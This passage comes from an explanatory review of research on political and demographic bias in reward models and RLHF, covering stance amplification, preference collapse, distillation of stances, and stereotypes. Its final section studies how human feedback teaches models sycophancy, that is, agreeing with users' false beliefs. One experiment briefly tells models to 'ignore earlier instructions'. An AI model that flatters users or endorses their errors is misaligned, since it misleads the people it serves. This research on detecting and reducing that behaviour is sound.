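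Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma model, using the same data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed during roughly the first third of training, and then stopped narrowing. The preference data pulled the models closer together, as the Gemma-based one came to rate words like "choice" more highly and the Llama-based one came to rate "families" more highly.

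To test how much data weakens the effect, the team trained further pairs of models on between 13,000 and 106,000 preferences from a second dataset. More data reduced the gap between the models in a pair, and it took about 100,000 preferences to bring them close together. The source of the data made little difference. PRISM has about 27,000 comparisons, well short of 100,000.

A reward model built on Qwen, a Chinese family of models, favoured communion more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and the gap between it and the others did not close even at 100,000 pairs, the largest amount of data. Another team trained two reward models, one based on Llama and one on Gemma, on more than 630,000 preferences, and these also still differed widely. That team used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, which may have preserved its values too.

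Preference pairs only constrain the scores of answers similar to those the raters compared. For other answers, a reward model has to generalise from what its base model had already learned, and the base model's influence probably lasts longest there. The experiments show that at least the relative weight a reward model gives to agency and communion comes partly from pretraining. We can't infer how much of what the Llama-based and Gemma-based models have in common comes from raters, because their pretraining data may have pushed both in the same direction.

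The tests also used single words, and a high score for the word "freedom" is not a stance. The study did not test whether a Llama-based reward model favours arguments such as "people have a right not to vote".

### Whether a left lean reflects bias or facts

In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) looked for political leanings in reward models. They had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning position on the same topic. One pair set a call for police reform against a call to give the police more power. They then compared the reward models' average scores for the left-leaning and right-leaning statements.

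Three existing reward models, trained on ordinary preference data, all scored the left-leaning statements higher on average. The lean was stronger in the larger models, though these also had different training data. Raters' opinions could have caused the lean, so the team next trained reward models on data that was supposed to contain no opinions. They used four datasets of true and false statements: one from Wikipedia, one from science questions, one from questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions, and one of simple facts and falsehoods written by language models. They trained three sizes of Pythia on each dataset, and in 11 of the 12 cases the left-leaning statements still scored higher.

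If each case were an independent coin toss, a result favouring the left at least this strongly would occur about 0.3% of the time. The cases are not independent, because they share datasets and base models, but the pattern is hard to dismiss as chance and has several possible explanations.

Fulay and colleagues checked whether political material in the training data could explain the lean. They found that such material made up about 2% of one dataset and under 1% of the others. They removed it before training, and the lean still appeared.

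The models might also have learned to respond to style. If false statements and right-leaning statements both used "not" more often, a reward model could learn to give lower scores to statements containing the word. To check this, the team trained a simple model that uses only sequences of up to three words. It showed a similar lean for the facts that language models had written, so style may well explain that case. For the other three datasets, its results had no clear relation to the reward models' results.

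Left-leaning statements may also score higher because they are more often true, or more often rest on scientific findings. If so, the lean should be strong on climate change and weak on questions of value. The table shows the gap for several topics, with negative numbers meaning that left-leaning statements scored higher. Each column is in its own group's reward units, so the two columns can't be compared with each other.

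| Topic | Existing reward models | Reward models trained on truthfulness data |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.54 | −0.12 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

The existing reward models fit the prediction fairly well, with their largest gap on climate change. The models trained on truthfulness data do not fit it, because their gap is small on climate change and largest on labour unions, where much of the disagreement is about values. The small gap on climate change may be partly because the team had removed questions about it from the training data. But if training on facts from Wikipedia and school science changes a reward model's scores on unions, something other than the truth of the statements is probably involved.

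The base model is a plausible source of the left lean. Pythia may have learned from its pretraining text that factual writing and left-leaning positions tend to occur together, so training on facts could raise the scores of both. Fulay and colleagues left the cause open, and warned that their reward models may have learned quirks of the datasets instead of truth, and that GPT-3.5 may have written the left- and right-leaning statements differently. Training the same models to prefer the false statements would be a useful check, because if they still leaned left, truthfulness could not be the cause.

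*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (Hagendorff, 2025) argues that any model that is harmless and honest, as developers intend, will lean left, so researchers shouldn't treat the lean as a fault. In Hagendorff's view, avoiding harm means opposing discrimination and exclusion, which are concerns the left emphasises. Honesty means following the best evidence, and rejection of the evidence on climate change and vaccines is more common on the far right. Hagendorff concludes that anyone who tries to remove the lean is working against alignment. The paper cites the results of Fulay and colleagues as support.

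The researchers whom Hagendorff criticises see the lean as a risk to public debate and elections, and many call for models that are impartial or reflect the range of opinion in society. Some developers have moved in that direction. Meta said in 2025 that it wanted its Llama models to be able to explain both sides of a contentious issue.

Hagendorff's argument is strongest where a political position depends on a false claim. A model that corrects errors about vaccines will disagree more often with whichever side makes more of them. The argument is much weaker on compulsory voting or tax rates, where a model can be honest about the evidence without taking either side. The argument about harm also depends on whose idea of harm developers adopt. Hagendorff notes that conservatives give more weight to loyalty, authority and sanctity, and that developers' guidelines leave these values out. But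 if the political lean comes from what developers chose to put in their guidelines, different guidelines could produce a different lean.

The evidence from reward models doesn't support the claim that a left lean is inevitable either. One of the 12 truthfulness-trained cases did not lean left, and both groups of models favoured the right on taxation. Hagendorff also holds that the lean enters during post-training rather than just being absorbed from pretraining text. Christian and colleagues' results make it doubtful that values in general can be traced so cleanly to one stage. When asked for the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based ones did, and words about care, loyalty and sanctity lower. These tests did not cover political positions, so post-training could still be the main source of a political lean.

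Elle's audit and that of Fulay and colleagues measure different things, so their results can differ without conflicting. Both included a reward model called UltraRM, which clearly favoured the left-leaning statements, yet Elle's models were closest to Southerners and people with less education. A reward model can score left-leaning statements slightly higher on most topics and still have shares so even that they best match a group with mixed opinions.

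### How closely reward models agree with different groups

Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, avoided the problem of scale by turning each PRISM participant's ratings into pairs of answers. They then counted how often each of nine reward models ranked a pair in the same order as the participant. For each of nine attributes, they reported the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest agreement. The table gives the results for seven of the attributes.

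| Attribute | Smallest gap in any model (percentage points) | Largest gap | Models with a statistically significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 | 16.1 | 8 of 9 |
| English proficiency | 4.2 | 11.1 | 4 of 9 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 | 8.4 | 9 of 9 |
| Location | 2.7 | 8.1 | 8 of 9 |
| Education | 2.5 | 6.0 | 2 of 9 |
| Gender | 0.8 | 5.6 | 4 of 9 |
| Age | 1.0 | 5.4 | 8 of 9 |

Li and colleagues conclude that religion, ethnicity and location matter most. But a gap between the two most extreme groups tends to be larger when there are many groups or when some are small, and both are true of religion. One reward model's 10.1-point gap between religions could easily have been chance. The differences by ethnicity are smaller but more consistent.

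A reward model can also have a low rate of agreement with a group without favouring anyone else's opinions. If the group's members rate answers inconsistently, or disagree with each other, no reward model can agree with them often. For example, people who read English less easily might rate English answers less consistently.

In a second, more direct test of opinions, Li and colleagues had language models such as GPT-4o answer controversial questions as a member of each group, then scored the answers with a reward model. Answers given as a non-religious person scored higher on average (−6.33) than those given as a member of any religion, and answers given as a Buddhist (−7.23) or a follower of a folk religion (−7.22) scored lowest. Answers given as a white person scored higher than those for other ethnic groups, and answers given as a non-binary person scored lower than those for men or women.

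Language models wrote all the answers, with none from real members of these groups, which is a serious weakness. The models may have exaggerated each group's opinions, as the model Durmus and colleagues tested did with Russians. If GPT-4o writes a cruder answer for a Buddhist than for an atheist, a reward model might mark it down for being crude. Li and colleagues suggest that the favoured groups supply more of the preference data, but they didn't know who the raters were, and the favouritism could come from the base model instead.

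*Aligning Language Models* deals with the quality of the answer by holding it fixed.

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) tested Skywork-Reward-V2, a recent reward model built on Qwen3, by changing only a demographic detail in the prompt and scoring the same answer under both versions. The reward model tended to score the answer higher when the prompt mentioned a white or male person. A bonus that applied equally to every answer wouldn't change what a language model learns, because only the differences between scores on the same prompt matter. But the reward model also gave higher scores to answers tailored to the version of the prompt it was scoring. Training on its scores would therefore encourage a language model to answer people differently according to their race or gender.

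Li and colleagues also tried to reduce the differences between groups. They took pairs of answers written for different groups and trained the reward model to give both the same score, with a penalty for changing its parameters too much. In a reward model built on Llama, the average gap in agreement between groups fell from 5.5 to 3.1 points, but accuracy also fell, from 91.6% to 81.8% on ordinary chat and from 84.9% to 73.9% on harder chat examples.

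Part of the improvement may be a side effect of that loss. A reward model that chose at random would agree with every group half the time, so there would be no gap between groups. Li and colleagues report that agreement rose for some poorly matched groups, which random choice wouldn't achieve, but fell slightly for some well-matched ones.

### Stereotypes and benchmark scores

Developers often choose a reward model by its rank on RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score. It covers chat, reasoning and safety, but includes little on social attitudes. Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested 27 models to see whether higher-ranked ones show less stereotyping. Some were ordinary reward models, and others were language models trained with DPO or similar methods, whose implicit rewards were used as scores.

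The main test, StereoSet, contains 2,123 pairs of sentences. One example introduces a Hispanic professor, who in one sentence came to the country illegally and in the other is a legal citizen. The table shows how often five leading reward models preferred the sentence that contradicts the stereotype. A model with no preference would score 50%.

| Reward model | RewardBench score | Gender | Profession | Race | Religion | All pairs |
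|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-70B | 95.0 | 37% | 39% | 56% | 56% | 47% |
| Skywork-8B | 92.8 | 36% | 42% | 57% | 60% | 49% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 90.5 | 33% | 39% | 54% | 54% | 46% |
| InternLM2-7B | 87.6 | 48% | 52% | 67% | 67% | 59% |
| Eurus-7B | 83.2 | 36% | 40% | 50% | 58% | 45% |

Skywork favours stereotypes about gender and profession but disfavours those about race and religion. These preferences cancel out, so its overall figure of 49% looks almost neutral. The religion figures rest on 78 pairs, so they are less certain than the others. The gender result extends beyond these five models. Of the 16 ordinary reward models in the study, 12 significantly preferred gender stereotypes and none significantly preferred the opposite.

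Across the 24 models with published RewardBench scores, those with higher scores tended to show less racial stereotyping (a rank correlation of 0.56) and less religious stereotyping (0.52). They tended to show more gender stereotyping (−0.37), but this could be chance. Among ordinary reward models alone, the gender correlation was 0.18, also indistinguishable from zero.

An earlier study was more optimistic about benchmark rank. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*

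 tested eight leading reward models and found statistically significant differences between demographic groups in all of them. In that 2025 study, however, the two models at the top of RewardBench had the smallest differences. One of the two was ArmoRM, which has the strongest preference for gender stereotypes in the table above. Ghazaryan and Dönmez also found ArmoRM almost perfectly balanced on a different gender test, which compares sentences that differ only in whether they use "he" or "she". A reward model can therefore look fair on one test and biased on another, even when both concern gender.

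Elle's results on stereotypes were also mixed, with no common pattern across the seven reward models on StereoSet, though UltraRM preferred stereotypes about every type of group. Ghazaryan and Dönmez also found that UltraRM favoured stereotypes. It chose the sentence contradicting the stereotype only about 32% of the time, the lowest rate among the 27 models they tested.

A reward model that avoids stereotypes can also favour irrelevant text. Ghazaryan and Dönmez gave the models a choice between a stereotyped sentence that followed from the context and an irrelevant one, such as a remark about a bruised knee after the introduction of the professor. Four of the five leading models preferred the relevant sentence in 87% to 95% of pairs. InternLM2, which had avoided stereotypes most, preferred the irrelevant one in 56%. A developer who used it to pick the best of several answers might get answers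 that avoid the subject. But when the researchers added an instruction to continue the text, InternLM2 behaved much like the other four and favoured stereotypes slightly overall, so both its avoidance of stereotypes and its preference for irrelevant sentences depended on the wording of the prompt.

The link between benchmark rank and stereotypes about race and religion comes almost entirely from differences between families of base models, rather than from better training. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared models only with others from the same family, the correlations fell to about zero. The base model predicted how far a reward model would avoid these stereotypes better than the benchmark score did.

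## How training on preferences changes a model's stances

A reward model's preferences reach users only after a developer trains a language model on its scores. This training can turn a slight preference into a stance the language model takes almost every time, even if the reward model reflects its raters' choices perfectly.

### Why a small majority can become a near-certainty

From an even start, the raters' 60–40 split over compulsory voting led to a model that argued for it 60% of the time with β, the strength of the KL penalty, at 1, and 98% of the time with β at 0.1. Odds make the reason easier to see. If the reward model has learned the raters' split exactly, the best solution to the RLHF problem gives

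odds after training = starting odds × (raters' odds)^(1/β)

A 60–40 split means odds of 1.5. A β of 1 leaves those odds unchanged, while a β of 0.1 raises them to the tenth power, which makes them about 58. The table shows the majority answer's share for this and other splits, again assuming the model starts evenly split between the answers.

| Raters' split | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
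| 51–49 | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 60–40 | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 70–30 | 70% | 84% | Over 99.9% |
| 90–10 | 90% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the minority's answer almost disappears. Without a KL penalty, it disappears completely, even if the majority is only 51–49. Such a model earns a high reward while ignoring minority preferences, as the review *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes.

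If 60% of raters favour compulsory voting, the reward in RLHF still pushes the model to favour it more than 60% of the time. Switching one more conversation in a hundred to the higher-scoring answer raises the average reward by the same amount whether the model already gives that answer 50% or 97% of the time. Only the KL penalty limits this shift, and it compares the model with its starting version, not with the raters. With β at 0.1, the model would end up at 60% only if it favoured compulsory voting 2.5% of the time before RLHF.

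Developers want this sharpening for many qualities. If 60% of raters can tell which of two explanations is clearer, nobody benefits from getting the less clear one 40% of the time. But the same training also sharpens the stances a model expresses.

A different training objective would make the language model match the reward model's probabilities. Xiao and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output, which makes each answer's ideal share proportional to the exponential of its reward, exp(r(y)), so a 60–40 split stays 60–40. On its own, the bonus also encouraged gibberish, and one model answered a question by repeating the word "thank". They then applied the bonus only to answers to which the starting model gave a reasonably high probability. In a Llama 2 model, this reduced the KL divergence between the language model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to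 1.57, which is still a large mismatch.

Developers can also train on survey results directly. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) reports that training on Pew's survey results for one topic brought a model's answers closer to people's on almost every other topic. But the training covered only the letters of multiple-choice answers, and the model's free-form answers did not change discernibly.

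### OpenAI's early feedback-trained models

In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues found something like preference collapse in a commercial model. They compared four base models, which had no post-training, with five that developers had trained further on human feedback. One of the five, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99% probability on a single answer. For example, it assigned over 99% probability to approving of Joe Biden, though real Democrats were more divided.

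The table compares that model with davinci, one of OpenAI's base models, using OpinionQA's score, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

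After training on feedback, the model matched every group's opinions less well, but its match with liberals and high earners fell least, so it moved towards them only relative to other groups. Santurkar and colleagues saw the same shift towards educated people.

The score may explain part of this. It favours base models because they spread their probability fairly evenly across answers, especially when they are compared with divided groups such as people with low incomes. A model can lose that advantage by becoming more certain, even if it still favours the same answers. Santurkar and colleagues therefore also compared text-davinci-003 with each political group's most common answers on contentious topics. It came close to those of liberals and moderates, which suggests that it really did lean their way.

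Feedback training did not have this effect on every model or topic. A feedback-trained model from AI21 Labs matched most groups about as well as the company's base models did, and text-davinci-003 was closer to conservatives on religion.

The InstructGPT contractors were mostly young and educated, but OpenAI had not disclosed who supplied the data for its commercial models. Santurkar and colleagues therefore warned against blaming OpenAI's raters for those models' stances.

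### What tests of recent models show

The loss of variety persists in some newer models. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) used 59 Pew questions about economics to test three open models before and after post-training. In the first task, each model repeatedly answered in its own words as a survey participant, and another model sorted the replies into Pew's four options. In the second task, each tested model estimated the share of people who would choose each option. The table shows the average distance from people's real answers, so lower is better. An even split across the options would score 0.582.

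| Model | Answering, base | Answering, post-trained | Estimating, base | Estimating, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.457 | 0.703 | 0.492 | 0.422 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.415 | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.603 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.443 | 0.643 | 0.460 | 0.347 |

After post-training, the models were generally better at describing the spread of opinion but worse at reproducing it. Two of them did worse than an even split when they answered as participants. The post-trained models also exaggerated the differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans about twofold, while the base models understated them. Because the models replied in free text, a bias towards the letter A can't explain these results. The results may not hold for the leading commercial models, whose developers don't release base versions.

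The opinion shares a model states can closely match a country's opinions without the model sharing those opinions. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) ranked 66 countries and regions by how closely their opinions matched the shares that a post-trained Olmo model stated. Mongolia came second because its opinions are spread almost evenly. The probabilities the model gave to its own answers followed a different pattern from the shares it stated.

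The left lean persists too, at least in some settings. *PoliticsBench* (2026) put eight models through role-played scenarios and scored them on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to 100 (most liberal). Seven averaged between 19 and 39, while Grok averaged about −8, which was statistically indistinguishable from neutral. The benchmark tested only finished models, so it can't show when they acquired the lean.

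*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) found no such lean when an older model, Llama 3.1 8B, could answer freely. Tam gave the base and post-trained versions the beginnings of 84 sentences, such as "Medicare for All would". The base model continued some in a left-wing voice, for instance calling access to abortion a right, and others in a right-wing voice, calling Medicare for All a disaster. The post-trained version listed arguments or described the policy without taking sides.

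Tam suggests that the left lean found in other studies may come from forcing models to choose an answer. That could explain many questionnaire results, but not necessarily those from role-play. Post-training may make a model balanced when it speaks as an assistant but still narrow the range of its answers when it has to choose one. Tam also found signs that the model still represented partisanship internally, so a prompt that reveals the user's politics might bring partisan answers back.

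### Mixing two groups' opinions

Developers change many things at once during post-training, so comparing a model before and after it can't show how much the mix of opinions in the data matters. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues controlled the mix themselves. They used OpinionQA questions on which two groups had different majority answers: 200 questions for groups divided by political party, 156 by education and 104 by religion. For each pair of groups, they built 11 training sets, in which the share of examples giving the first group's answer rose from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps.

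They trained three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B) in five ways, all starting with supervised fine-tuning. Some models stopped there, while others went on to DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a question and reinforces those with higher rewards than the rest. The data mix varied only in the last stage, and earlier stages used balanced data.

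Half of the experiment's test questions were reworded versions of questions in the training data, and the other half were new. The team counted the model's answers that matched either group's majority and calculated the first group's share. If 70% of the training examples gave Democrats' answers and 90% of the model's counted answers then matched the Democratic majority, the model had amplified the imbalance by 20 percentage points.

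All three models amplified the imbalance for party, education and religion on the covered questions. The amplification persisted when the team added general training data, trained every parameter, or started from models that had already been post-trained.

The sharpening formula can't be the whole explanation, because supervised fine-tuning, which involves neither a reward nor a KL penalty, also caused strong amplification. Another possible cause is that the team recorded each model's most likely answer. If a model gave Democrats' answer a probability of 70% on every question, it would count as agreeing with Democrats every time. But the pattern remained when Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities, so this can't fully explain it either.

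Training that ended with GRPO amplified the imbalance least, especially when DPO came before it. The team attributes this to DPO making a model so confident that nearly all its sampled answers are the same, which leaves GRPO with few differences in reward to learn from. If so, low amplification partly means that the model learned little in the last stage. A last stage with no effect would leave the model near its initial even split and count as no amplification.

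On new questions, the models' stances moved in the same direction as the training data but were less lopsided. They shifted most as the mix in the data went from 30% to 70%, then levelled off. Training a model on some political questions can therefore also change its stances on others.

Training models to write out their reasoning before answering largely removed the amplification. The models favored each group in about the same proportions as the training data. Because the data was unbalanced, they still learned its preference and were not neutral.

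### Undoing a stance and passing it on

Liu and colleagues next tried to undo the stances they had created. They began with 11 versions of Llama, whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0% to 99%, and trained each one further on every mix.

A second round of supervised fine-tuning brought every model to an even balance, whatever its original lean, when each side supplied 40% to 60% of the new examples. DPO on balanced data left the models close to where they had started, and the most partisan ones needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach an even balance. With some training sequences that included GRPO, no mix of data could restore balance in certain models. DPO followed by GRPO preserved the original lean most strongly.

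Models that reach the same stance by different routes can also differ in how firmly they hold it, which a survey of the finished models could not reveal. The team told models that favoured Democrats' answers to ignore earlier instructions and choose the Republican one. Among models trained in two stages, those with a neutral first stage switched on 39% of the relevant questions, compared with 14% for those that had favoured Democrats from the start.

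Stances also spread from one model to another. Developers often train a small "student" model on a larger "teacher" model's answers, a technique called distillation. Liu and colleagues had teachers with opposite leanings answer non-opinion questions about pronouns, general knowledge and school mathematics. Students trained on these answers picked up some of their teacher's political, educational or religious leaning. This happened with all three kinds of question and all three student models, two of which came from different model families than the teacher.

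A student's stance may therefore have no connection with the raters its own developer hired. The experiment also used survey answers in place of raters' judgments, so it shows that opinions in training data can cause a stance, but not how often real raters put such opinions there. It also can't measure what the models had learned in pretraining, because before any post-training they picked the first option on at least 95% of questions, whatever it was.

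### Which stage sets the stance

Real preference data contains far less disagreement about opinions than Liu and colleagues' data. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models through training on widely used datasets. At regular intervals, they asked each model 550 questions adapted from PRISM, on 11 topics including immigration and abortion. GPT-4o then classified each answer's stance on the issue as supportive, opposed or neutral.

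Supervised fine-tuning changed models' stances quickly, and the change depended on the dataset. After a small Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots, its share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. With Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, the neutral share rose by only one point and the supportive share by 15. Bhatia and colleagues trace WildChat's effect to GPT-3.5, which wrote answers in the dataset and often avoided taking sides. In that case, the Llama model picked up the habit from GPT-3.5's answers, and any influence from raters was indirect.

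The team then continued training with three preference methods, PPO, DPO and SimPO. PPO is the reinforcement learning algorithm usually used with a separate reward model, and SimPO is a variant of DPO that drops the comparison with the starting model. The table shows how much the shares of supportive and neutral answers changed, in percentage points, after training on UltraFeedback, a popular dataset.

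| Topic | Support: PPO | Support: DPO | Support: SimPO | Neutral: PPO | Neutral: DPO | Neutral: SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 | +7 | +11 | −5 | −13 | −10 |
| Immigration | +11 | +2 | +18 | −10 | −12 | −17 |
| Climate change | +20 | +1 | +27 | −18 | −10 | −24 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe these changes as minimal. That seems to understate the change on climate change, where SimPO increased support by 27 points. Neutral answers also became less common in all nine cases, so preference training had a consistent effect, though usually a smaller one than supervised fine-tuning on WildChat had.

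The team suspected that preference training had so little effect because the chosen and rejected answers in each pair usually took the same stance and differed only in style. To test this, they had a language model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, then always marked the same side as chosen. When the supportive answers were chosen, DPO increased a small Llama model's support for immigration by 53 points, SimPO increased it by 15, and PPO left it unchanged. When the opposing answers were chosen, DPO moved the model only partway toward opposition. Like Liu and colleagues, they found that DPO strengthens a stance more easily than it reverses one.

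In theory, PPO and DPO should produce the same model from the same data and β. The large difference here must come from the settings or from how close each method got to its ideal solution. Bhatia and colleagues found that PPO moved stances further when they reduced β, as the sharpening formula predicts. The formula therefore predicts the direction of a change better than its size.

Whatever the training method, raters with strong views on immigration can't pass those views on to a model by choosing between two neutral answers that differ only in how well they are organised.

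### Shifts towards the developer's side

In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared base and post-trained models to look for stances on international conflicts. The models came from three Western developers (Mistral, Meta and Google) and four Chinese ones (Alibaba, Baichuan, Zhipu and 01.AI). They read short accounts of incidents between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and chose which country had acted more justifiably. The researchers also swapped the countries' roles and asked which had acted less justifiably. Their main results use 31 of the 79 scenarios, those in which the two questions generally produced opposite answers, as they would if the models had a real preference.

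The table shows how favourable the Chinese models were towards China when prompted in English. Favourability is measured in log-odds, where 0 is neutral and +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour.

| Model | Base | Post-trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

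All three Western models became less favourable to China, by 0.72 to 2.04. So six of the seven models, all but Yi, shifted towards the side of their developer's country or region. If each direction were equally likely, a result at least this lopsided would occur one time in eight. A test that also accounts for the size of the shifts gives a probability of about 3%, but it uses the same seven models.

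Several details weaken the pattern further. GLM's base version behaved so differently from the others that it may already have had some instruction training. Without GLM, five of the six remaining models fit the pattern, and chance would produce a result that lopsided about 22% of the time. Mistral's base model hardly ever gave a valid answer, so its change is unreliable. The Western models count as favouring their own side because they turned against China. Mistral, which is French-made, favoured France when prompted in French but not in English.

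Qwen is the strongest case. Its odds in China's favour rose from about even to 18 to 1, and more than a third of the effect remained when it was told to be neutral. But when Bladon and Bent let it explain its reasoning in a sentence or two, its score fell to +0.84 and its final choices split almost evenly. Letting Google's and Zhipu's models explain their reasoning also made them much less favourable to China, so the benefit of reasoning that Liu and colleagues found may not extend to every kind of question.

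Despite the paper's title, the comparison includes no information about the humans involved. Post-training uses example answers, safety rules and often other models' output, as well as raters' choices, and any of these could have changed the models' stances. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that they can't identify which stage was responsible, or tell a deliberate policy from a side effect. They suggest studying models whose developers release a copy after every stage. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) used such models to study a different question and found that post-training made four open models more likely to agree with a stance the user had stated.

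### What was there before post-training

A base model that tests as neutral may still have a political leaning, since its answers may be too inconsistent for the test to detect one. Another way to look for a leaning is to examine the model's training text. Ceron, Stammbach and colleagues (2025) did this in *What Is the Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* for OLMo 2, whose developer has published its training data. They used a language model to label large samples of documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

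| Training data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| Later pretraining | 5.2% | 1.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.5% | 0.12% |
| DPO | 1.8% | 0.29% |

Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in the training data at every stage. The base model already favoured mostly left-leaning positions on policy issues such as welfare and the environment. After post-training, the model took similar positions, often a little more strongly. Ceron and colleagues conclude that the lean probably forms in pretraining, contrary to Hagendorff's view that it enters in post-training. The positions could have become stronger because the model leaned further left or because it answered more consistently, and their test can't separate the two.

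They also compared the stances in the data with the model's own on eight policy issues and found an average correlation of 0.90. This is limited evidence of when the model learned its stances, because the datasets from different stages take similar stances on many of the issues. A model that learned its stances from any one of them would correlate with the others too. The ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents is highest in the fine-tuning data, at about 12 to 1. Counting left-leaning documents also reveals little about what DPO teaches, which depends on how the chosen answers differ from the rejected ones.

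These findings are compatible with a large effect from post-training. OLMo 2 could have acquired a general political lean from its pretraining text, and Qwen could have acquired its preference for China during post-training. Christian and colleagues' experiments show that reward models also inherit values from pretraining, so a shift during RLHF doesn't necessarily come from the raters.

To attribute a model's stance to raters, researchers would have to train copies of one model on different people's choices among the same answers, keeping everything else fixed. None of these studies did that. The Community Alignment dataset would allow a small version of the experiment, because it links many judgments of the same answers to individual raters.

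## Why human feedback can reward agreeing with the user

Real users often reveal their opinion in the prompt, unlike in the compulsory voting examples so far. For instance, a user might write, "I think voting should be compulsory. Am I right?" If raters favour the answer that agrees with the user, training can teach a model to change its stance to suit whoever is asking. This is one cause of sycophancy, which means agreement or flattery that serves the user badly.

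### How a reward model learns to favour agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, 2026) suggest two reasons raters might favour answers that agree with the user. Such an answer can seem kinder or more supportive, even to a rater who doesn't share the user's view. Raters who do share the view may prefer the answer because it matches their own opinion.

If raters follow their own opinions, what the reward model learns depends on whether they judge answers to their own prompts or other people's. Suppose 60% of people favour compulsory voting and everyone picks the answer they agree with. When raters judge answers to other people's prompts, 60% choose the one in favour, whatever the user thinks. The reward model learns a stance on compulsory voting, but no general preference for agreeing with the user. When users judge answers to their own prompts, supporters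 choose the answer in favour and opponents choose the one against. The chosen answer always agrees with the user, so the reward model can learn to reward agreement itself.

Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture, but have not tested, that models become more sycophantic when the same people write the prompts and rate the answers. PRISM's participants rated answers to their own prompts, as users do when they click thumbs-up buttons. InstructGPT's contractors mostly rated answers to other people's prompts.

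Real raters are less consistent, so suppose they choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time, whichever side the user takes. The fitted gap is again 0.41, but in favour of agreement. If the model starts out equally likely to agree or disagree and β is 0.1, it would end up agreeing with 98% of supporters and 98% of opponents, which a comparison with survey totals would not reveal.

Shapira and colleagues give an exact formula for the change, assuming ideal training. If p is the share of the starting model's answers that agree with the user, then

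change in that share = p × (1 − p) × (M₁ − M₀)/Z

M₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing answers, M₀ is the same average over the others, and Z is the average over all answers. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of the quantity it stands for here.)

Training increases agreement when M₁ is larger than M₀. When β is high, this is nearly the same as comparing average scores, but when β is low, a few very high-scoring answers can outweigh the rest. Suppose that answers correcting the user all score 0, while a tenth of the agreeing answers score 1 and the others score −0.5, so agreeing answers score lower on average. If the model agrees half the time before training, training with β at 1 reduces agreement to 45%, but training with β at 0.1 raises it to more than 99.9%.

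With a gap of 0.41 and β at 0.1, a model that agreed with a false belief 1% of the time before training would agree 37% of the time afterwards. Shapira and colleagues' conclusion that a model confident in its knowledge is effectively safe from the effect therefore seems too strong. The factor p × (1 − p) is close to zero when the starting model almost never agrees with a false belief, but the total change over training can still be large.

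The team also measured how often public reward models score agreement with a false belief above correction. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each question, they had a language model write 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsements scored higher on average for about 30–40% of the questions. The team then tested best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes several answers and the one the reward model scores highest is kept. Choosing from more answers made agreement more common on the questions where endorsements scored higher, and rarer on the rest.

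Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief. The penalty would be just large enough to stop training from making such answers more common. Developers would need a reliable way to detect agreement, which is often implicit. The penalty also wouldn't apply to answers that agree with a user's view on compulsory voting, because neither side's view is false.

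### The early experiments

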